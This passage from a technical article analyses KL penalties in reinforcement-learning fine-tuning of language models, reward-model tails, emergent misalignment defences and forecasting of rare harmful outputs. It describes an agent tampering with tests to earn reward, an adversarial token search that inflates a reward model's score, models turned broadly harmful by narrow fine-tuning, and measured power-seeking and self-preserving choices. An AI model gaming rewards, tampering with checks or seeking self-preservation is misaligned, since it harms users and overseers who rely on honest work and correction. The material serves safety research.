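Forward KL preserved more mathematical ability at every model size, so model size alone doesn't explain why reverse KL did better in Yao and colleagues' experiment with a small model. The score of −340 means that the largest model lost 4.4 times as much mathematical ability with reverse KL as with no penalty. This may exaggerate the damage, because if the model with no penalty lost very little, even a small loss would produce a large negative score. The largest model also learned conversation less well with reverse KL, so that run may have had a more general problem.

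The source of the samples may again explain part of the advantage. The forward KL penalty uses stored answers from the reference, so the old solutions remain in the training data even after the policy stops producing them. When the researchers applied reverse KL only to correct answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score was 5. A policy that rarely answers correctly produces few samples to which this penalty applies.

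CoKL improved on forward KL by one or two points in mathematics and by two to eight points in conversation. In a simpler test with a small network, the researchers calculated the rewards and penalties exactly instead of sampling them. They compared penalties at settings that gave about 96% accuracy, which avoids the problem of comparing them at equal β. At those settings, CoKL preserved more of the distinct correct solutions than forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon did.

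### A capped penalty and its effect on calibration

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, try to protect what the reference knows while allowing new reasoning. They replace reverse KL with the skewed divergence

KL(π ‖ απ + (1 − α)π_ref),

where α is now the policy's share of the mixture. At α = 0 this is ordinary reverse KL. At their preferred value of 0.8, the policy can never give a token more than 1/0.8 times the mixture's probability, so the divergence is at most log 1.25, or 0.22 nats.

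Because of the cap, the penalty mainly discourages the loss of old behaviour, even though it derives from reverse KL. Compared with reverse KL, the pull back towards the reference is about half as strong when the policy makes a token 100 times rarer than the reference does, and about 200 times weaker when the policy makes it 100 times more common.

The researchers trained models on mathematics and measured calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They sampled ten answers to each question and treated the share matching the most common answer as the model's confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives results for GRPO, with four attempts per problem on the mathematics test.

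| Model | Penalty | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 41% | 49% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 61% | 35% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reverse KL | 51% | 48% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Skewed | 60% | 47% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 50% | 56% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 72% | 41% | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reverse KL | 60% | 58% | 0.10 |
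| Qwen2.5-7B | Skewed | 70% | 56% | 0.09 |

The skewed penalty kept nearly all the gain in mathematics and prevented most of the damage to calibration. Two other training algorithms gave similar results. The researchers attribute the damage that occurs without a penalty to rewarding or punishing every token in an answer equally. The smaller model became overconfident when they trained it only on correct answers. Training it only on incorrect answers made it less certain even when it was right, and its calibration error was even higher.

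It is less clear that the shape of the penalty explains the improvement. For small changes, the skewed divergence is about (1 − α)² times reverse KL, or 4% of it at α = 0.8. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.04, so the skewed one was about 25 times weaker near the reference. Reverse KL with a smaller coefficient might also have allowed larger gains in mathematics, but the experiments didn't test this. Confidence was also estimated from ten samples, which gives steps of 10%, too coarse to test calibration for rare errors.

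The cap also removes most of reverse KL's protection against new rare behaviours. Suppose again that the reference does something catastrophic once in a million answers, and a developer limits the divergence over whole answers to 0.1. Reverse KL allows the policy to do it in 1.2% of answers, while the skewed divergence with α = 0.8 allows it in about 90%.

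## Closeness to a reference as a safety claim: measurements on existing models

A small reverse KL from the reference limits the effect of reward errors only if they are light-tailed. The main measurements of reward tails are from 2024 and cover two small reward models. Since then, many developers have weakened or dropped the KL penalty, mostly for reasons unrelated to tails.

### The tails of reward models

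Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that they generated with the chat model Llama 2.

They used quantile plots and the Hill estimator to judge the tails. A quantile plot compares the sorted rewards with the values expected from a known distribution, such as a normal or exponential. The points fall on a straight line if the distribution fits, and bend away from it at the high end if the real tail is heavier. The Hill estimator in its usual form averages log(r/c) over the K highest rewards r, where c is the next highest reward. If the probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), the estimate should settle near 1/a over a range of K.

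The smaller model's rewards for random text and Starling's rewards for Llama's text both looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random text were heavy-tailed. One outlier suggested they were, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, which would correspond to a tail of x⁻⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results for Llama's text, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than a random one.

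The Hill estimate also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reward has no effect on training, but it moves a reward of 2.2 and a cutoff of 2.0 to 12.2 and 12.0, which lowers that reward's contribution to the estimate from 0.095 to 0.017.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-reward text with a method designed to attack language models. The method swapped tokens over 1,000 rounds to raise Starling's reward. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's text. (The paper's printed formula drops the minus sign, but its result includes it.) Llama's log-probability for the sequence was −1,340, or about −10 per token, so the text was close to random gibberish.

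Suppose a policy outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matches Llama. Its average reward rises by 0.01 × 2.57, or 0.026, and its reverse KL is about 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6), or 13.4 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same KL at n = 1.7 million, where it would raise a normally distributed reward by about five standard deviations.

The small gain is more informative than the large KL, which would fall below half a nat if the same policy used a fluent sequence with a log-probability of −50. Even a policy that always gave the best sequence would gain only 2.57 points, so the search found no rewards close to the enormous ones that catastrophic Goodhart requires. A stronger search might still find them.

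These measurements describe the reward, not its error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error. They acknowledge that true quality and the error could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out, but don't expect this in practice. Where safety is concerned, this exception seems quite plausible. Suppose an answer leads to a disaster and should score −1,000,000, but the reward model gives it an ordinary score of 2. The error is about a million, but it can't be detected from the distribution of rewards. Training would not especially favor this answer, but if it became more common by accident, a small KL would not limit the expected harm.

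The sample was also small given how rare the events of concern may be. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 answers has an 85% chance of including none of them.

There is little evidence from newer reward models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) list reward-model scores among the quantities that exhibit heavy tails, but they cite Kwa and colleagues, whose results mostly suggest that these scores are not heavy-tailed. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails by transforming the rewards.

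Rewards in many agent tasks are bounded, so they cannot be heavy-tailed. For example, a program that checks whether code passes its tests returns only "pass" or "fail". An agent that tampers with the tests gets no more reward than one that fixes the code, but the harm it does is not bounded in this way. Rewards in money or other open-ended quantities could still be heavy-tailed.

### The reference penalty in training recipes

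The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that older methods subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO usually adds it directly to the loss. According to Yao and colleagues, reverse KL is the default in popular training software such as verl.

*DAPO* (2025), an influential training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the learned reward model, which a policy can exploit, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30% with ordinary GRPO. The paper attributes the gain to five other changes and does not isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty. *Comparative Analysis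 and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says that removing it encourages exploration but warns that the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

DAPO still limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has risen by 28% since the policy generated the current batch, raising it further does not improve the training objective. This clipping keeps the policy near its most recent version, not near the original model. A token whose probability rose by 28% in each of 38 batches would become more than ten thousand times as likely.

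Other recipes keep a KL term to stabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without one when the only reward was a rare success at the end of a task, but that penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, since there was no separate reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) studied asynchronous training, in which a policy learns from answers its older versions produced. Training was stable with k1 subtracted from the reward or k3 added to the loss. It was less stable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward.

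DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, was also trained with a KL term. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (jianyuh, 2025) explains that the developers corrected the k3 estimator because its gradients can grow without limit when the policy gives a token far less probability than the reference does. The earlier example of a dropped token shows the same problem.

A penalty that is strong enough to stabilize training may be far too weak to keep rare behaviours rare. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, adds a KL term to the loss with a coefficient of 0.001. If this term acted as a reverse KL penalty, one unit of standardized reward would offset 1,000 nats, enough to make a behaviour certain even if its probability under the reference is 10⁻⁴³⁴. The recipe also uses the "low-variance" estimator, which usually means k3. In the loss, k3 acts on average like forward KL, so it restrains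 new behaviours even less than reverse KL would.

Some training recipes update the reference during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the regularized objective used to train the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 in rounds, and also studies resetting the reference. If each round finds the exact optimum under a reverse KL penalty of weight β, and the result becomes the next reference, then each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to normalization. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

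Small steps can therefore add up to a large change. If a harmful behaviour has a reference probability of one in a million and earns one more point of reward than any other behaviour, seven rounds at β = 0.5 raise its probability to 55%. No round moves the policy more than 0.46 nats from that round's reference, but the final policy's divergence from the original model is 6.9 nats. A report that the policy stayed close to its reference is uninformative unless it identifies the reference.

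### What a tested reference adds

If a developer checks 100,000 answers from the reference and finds none harmful, then with 95% confidence the reference's rate of harmful answers is at most about three in 100,000. A trained policy with a reverse KL of 1 nat per answer could still have a rate as high as 13%. If the developer instead checked 100,000 answers from the trained policy and found none harmful, that would limit the policy's rate to about three in 100,000 without using the divergence.

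Closeness to the reference could help more if the reference had a much longer record. After a billion harmless answers, the reference's rate of harmful answers is probably at most three in a billion. To show from this that the policy's rate is below one in a million, the developer would need a reverse KL of at most 0.000005 nats per answer. Even best-of-2 sampling, which can at most double the rate of any behaviour, has a KL of 0.19 nats. A limit on the largest density ratio would easily support the conclusion, but a developer can't establish one by sampling typical answers.

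Per-token averages are especially easy to misread because reinforcement learning tends to change few tokens. *FIPO* (2026) cites a finding by Meng and colleagues that the distribution over next tokens stayed the same in more than 98% of generation steps. If training changes one token in 50, with a KL of 0.5 nats at each, the average is only 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. *FIPO* also cites an argument by Huang and colleagues that standard metrics such as KL fail to locate these sparse changes, some of which decide the direction of a whole answer.

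### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment after they trained models to write insecure code and found that some also gave harmful answers to everyday questions. Emergent misalignment is a useful test of a KL penalty because the harm appears on prompts that the fine-tuning data don't cover.

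Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly harmful code or legal, medical or security advice. Each dataset supplied 5,400 training examples. One defence calculated the KL between the trained and original models on the fine-tuning examples and added 0.1 times this value to the loss. Another mixed in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did.

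The researchers then repeatedly asked 24 open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for alignment and coherence, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They also asked questions from the same field as the training data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

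| Training data | Unrelated questions: no defence | KL penalty | Harmless examples | Same field: no defence | KL penalty | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 52 | 26 | 53 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 23 | 9 | 22 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 52 | 36 | 52 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 17 | 7 | 18 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the harmful answers to unrelated questions in every case. It also lowered the rate in the larger model, from 41% to 6% after legal training and from 35% to 2.5% after medical training. In that model, it did better than the harmless examples on three of the four datasets.

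A 90% reduction still leaves a large increase over the original model, which gave harmful answers to 0.08% of the unrelated questions. With the KL penalty, the smaller model's rate after legal, medical or security training was 20 to 28 times the original rate. These multiples are rough because the 0.08% probably comes from one or two answers.

The larger model trained on code with the KL penalty had a measured rate of harmful answers of zero. All four of that model's rates under the penalty are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each was measured on 240 answers. Zero harmful answers out of 240 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%. Each result also comes from a single training run.

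The average divergence on the fine-tuning data seems to be a poor guide to harm on unrelated questions. Models trained with the added harmless examples learned the narrow bad behaviour about as thoroughly as models with no defence, so they had presumably moved about as far from the original model on that kind of prompt. Yet they gave far fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions than the models with no defence. At 7 billion parameters, they also gave fewer than the models with the KL penalty. The divergences are inferred from the models' behaviour, because Kaczér and colleagues compared penalty strengths rather than measured divergences.

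Penalizing a different measure of closeness, the squared distance between the two models' internal activations, did not help. After legal training, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 27% of unrelated questions with this penalty, compared with 25% with no defence. Results hardly changed across the penalty strengths tested, though even the strongest may have been too weak.

Part of the KL penalty's benefit may come from less learning overall, because it also cut harmful answers within the training field by 31% to 62% in the smaller model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour on other subjects. The harmless examples did separate learning from behaviour on other subjects, so the trade-off is avoidable.

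The penalty can also block useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues tried to teach the smaller model algebra with the meanings of +, −, × and ÷ swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but with the KL penalty the model scored at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 45% with it and 42% without.

In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty. It reached 88% with a KL coefficient of 0.1, 78% with 0.3 and 61% with 1.0. The experiment did not measure misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues also call the KL defence fragile, citing a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a little further training without the penalty brings back the broad misbehaviour.

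### Estimating rare outputs directly

Developers can also estimate the probability of a harmful output itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small set of prompts to forecast how often a model will misbehave on a much larger set. The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. A prompt the model almost always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

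This gives more information than a pass or fail on each prompt. If none of 1,000 prompts produces a harmful answer, a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a model whose worst prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one from a model whose worst prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance.

Small probabilities can also add up across prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. They also forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, and the share of prompts with elicitation probabilities above a chosen threshold.

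The forecasts use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is large. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If p_n is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line implies

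−log p_n = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants from the fit.

For example, suppose that −log p_n is 20 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 1,000. It halves each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 5 for n = 10,000 and 2.5 for n = 100,000.

| Number of prompts | −log p_n | Probability that one prompt in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
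| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

An evaluation with 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful answers from this model, but a deployment with a million prompts would almost certainly include some that often elicit them. The average probability of a harmful answer would give little warning of this, because the probability is negligible for nearly all prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. For most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, a calculation that needs only one pass through the model. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on far larger sets. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and as a baseline they fitted a normal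 distribution to all the scores.

| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The errors are large, but the probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. The extreme-value method estimated the worst-query risk to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It underestimated that risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline does badly because it fits a curve to ordinary prompts and assumes the tail follows it.

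One specific sentence is only a proxy for harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether they contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the worst-query risk was 5 percentage points.

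The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which is false if attackers adapt to the model. The tested deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluations, so forecasts for billions of prompts extrapolate further than anyone has checked. The line also depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample can change the forecast considerably.

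An unseen type of prompt is a more basic problem. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that reliably triggers harmful behaviour. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts will probably include no such prompt, and a line fitted to the other prompts can't reveal the trigger. Brehmer and Strokorb proved a similar limit for scores.

Developers could use the same measurements to check a claim of closeness to a reference. Comparing elicitation probabilities for the trained model and the reference on the same prompts would show whether training has made a particular harmful behaviour more likely, and on which prompts. A rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand would be obvious from this comparison, but would barely change the reverse KL for that prompt.
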